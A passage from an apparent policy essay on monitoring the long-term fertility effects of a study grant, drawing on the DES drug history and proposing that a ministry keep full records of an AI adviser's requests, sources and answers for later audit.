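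If births fell after the study grant launched, its supporters could blame housing costs or smartphones. To show that they were wrong, the ministry would need to compare districts that had the grant with districts still waiting for it.

### What drug monitoring can teach

Medicine has more experience than social policy in looking for late harm. Regulators usually approve a drug after trials lasting months or a few years, then keep collecting reports of side effects and can restrict or withdraw it. Few social programmes have anything similar. But even in medicine, harm to the next generation can take decades to find.

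From 1938 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Between 2 and 4 million women took it. In the 1960s, doctors at one Boston hospital diagnosed vaginal cancer in seven women aged 15 to 22 within three years. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* reports that nobody had diagnosed it in that age group before. Researchers studied the patients' families and linked the cancer to the DES that the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* puts the risk of this cancer at about one in 750 exposed women, and reports that doctors in some other countries went on prescribing DES into the 1980s.

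Doctors noticed this harm because the cancer was so unusual in young women. A small fall in family size would not stand out in this way, since many women have one child or none for other reasons. For example, in 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 33% of daughters exposed to DES had experienced infertility by age forty-five, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. They could show this only because they had followed a comparison group.

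Part of that group came from a trial in Chicago in the early 1950s. The trial had a comparison group and clearly found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, but nobody was required to act on the finding, and doctors prescribed the drug for almost twenty more years.

Researchers are still following the daughters of women who took DES. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, used cancer registries to study women born between 1947 and 1971, when DES use was most common. Among those aged 45 to 49, they counted 186 cases of the cancer, about three times the number expected from rates in older generations, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16 times. Because they knew when the women were born but not whose mothers had taken DES, most of the women they studied had never been exposed.

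Good records can also become less complete. A specialist registry at the University of Chicago received fewer reports after medical-privacy rules changed in 2003, just as many of the daughters were reaching midlife.

### Records of the advice

The ministry therefore needs a lasting record of who was offered the grant. It also needs a record of how the advice came about, so that later evaluators can find out what went wrong and whether the same adviser made similar mistakes elsewhere. It should keep:

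- the exact request, including any standing instructions that the ministry or supplier gave the model;
- the documents and search results the model used;
- every answer, including rejected drafts, and the changes officials made;
- the model's name, version and settings;
- the harm statement, the test results and the review record.

With these, an evaluator could repeat the original request and, as in a backtest, add a direct question about births. If the model still predicted no effect on births, the evaluator could check the studies it relied on. If its stored advice on housing and transport also favoured small families, the grant might be part of a wider tendency in its advice.

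The ministry can repeat the request only if it still has the same model. Suppliers update their models and retire old ones, so the contract could require the supplier to deposit a copy with the national archive. The ministry should also store the model's answers to the 60 audit questions and several variations of the grant request, because the supplier may refuse and nobody can be sure that a present-day model will still run in 27 years.

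The records could help other countries too. If one government found that its AI adviser had overlooked an effect on births, other governments that had used the same version could search their own records for similar advice.

### Withholding a benefit for decades

A young woman in a waiting district could reasonably object to earning 6% less so that the ministry can collect data. The ministry could reply that it doesn't yet know whether the grant is good for her overall, since it might leave her with fewer children than she wants. The ministry might also lack the money to start everywhere at once, in which case a lottery is fairer than letting ministers favour districts where they need votes.

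Both replies get weaker over time. After five years, the ministry will know that the grant raises earnings but almost nothing about its effect on completed fertility. Voters in the waiting districts will want the grant, and their representatives will find it hard to defend withholding it because of a harm that may not exist. Medical trials face similar pressure. When a drug works well early on, doctors often offer it to the comparison group, which ends the long-term comparison.

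Making ten districts wait 17 years would deny about 210,000 people the rise in earnings. If the grant lowers fertility as much as in the example, the delay would also result in about 32,000 more births than there would be without it. People will disagree about whether that is a fair exchange, so parliament should vote on the delay before the draw.

The ministry could offer the waiting districts the grant for shorter courses, which raises earnings by 3%. This would make the wait easier to accept but the results harder to interpret. If the shorter courses lowered fertility by 0.05, the difference between the two sets of districts would be 0.10 instead of 0.15, and the trial would need more than twice as many districts to detect it.

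Monitoring raises its own ethical problem, since women may not want the state to record how many children they have just because they once accepted a grant. The statistics office should keep the individual records, publish only group averages and give the education ministry no names. The thresholds must apply only to the policy, so that no official has a reason to pressure the women.

The monitoring has to last through about seven four-year parliaments, and in that time ministries merge, officials retire and governments look for savings. Parliament can make the monitoring harder to abandon by putting the thresholds in law, paying for the follow-up in advance, and placing copies of the records with both a university and the national archive.

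Later voters may disagree with the thresholds. They may decide that completed fertility of 1.65 is acceptable, or that even a fall of 0.05 is too much. They should be free to change the rule by public vote, but a minister shouldn't be able to get the same result by cancelling the survey.
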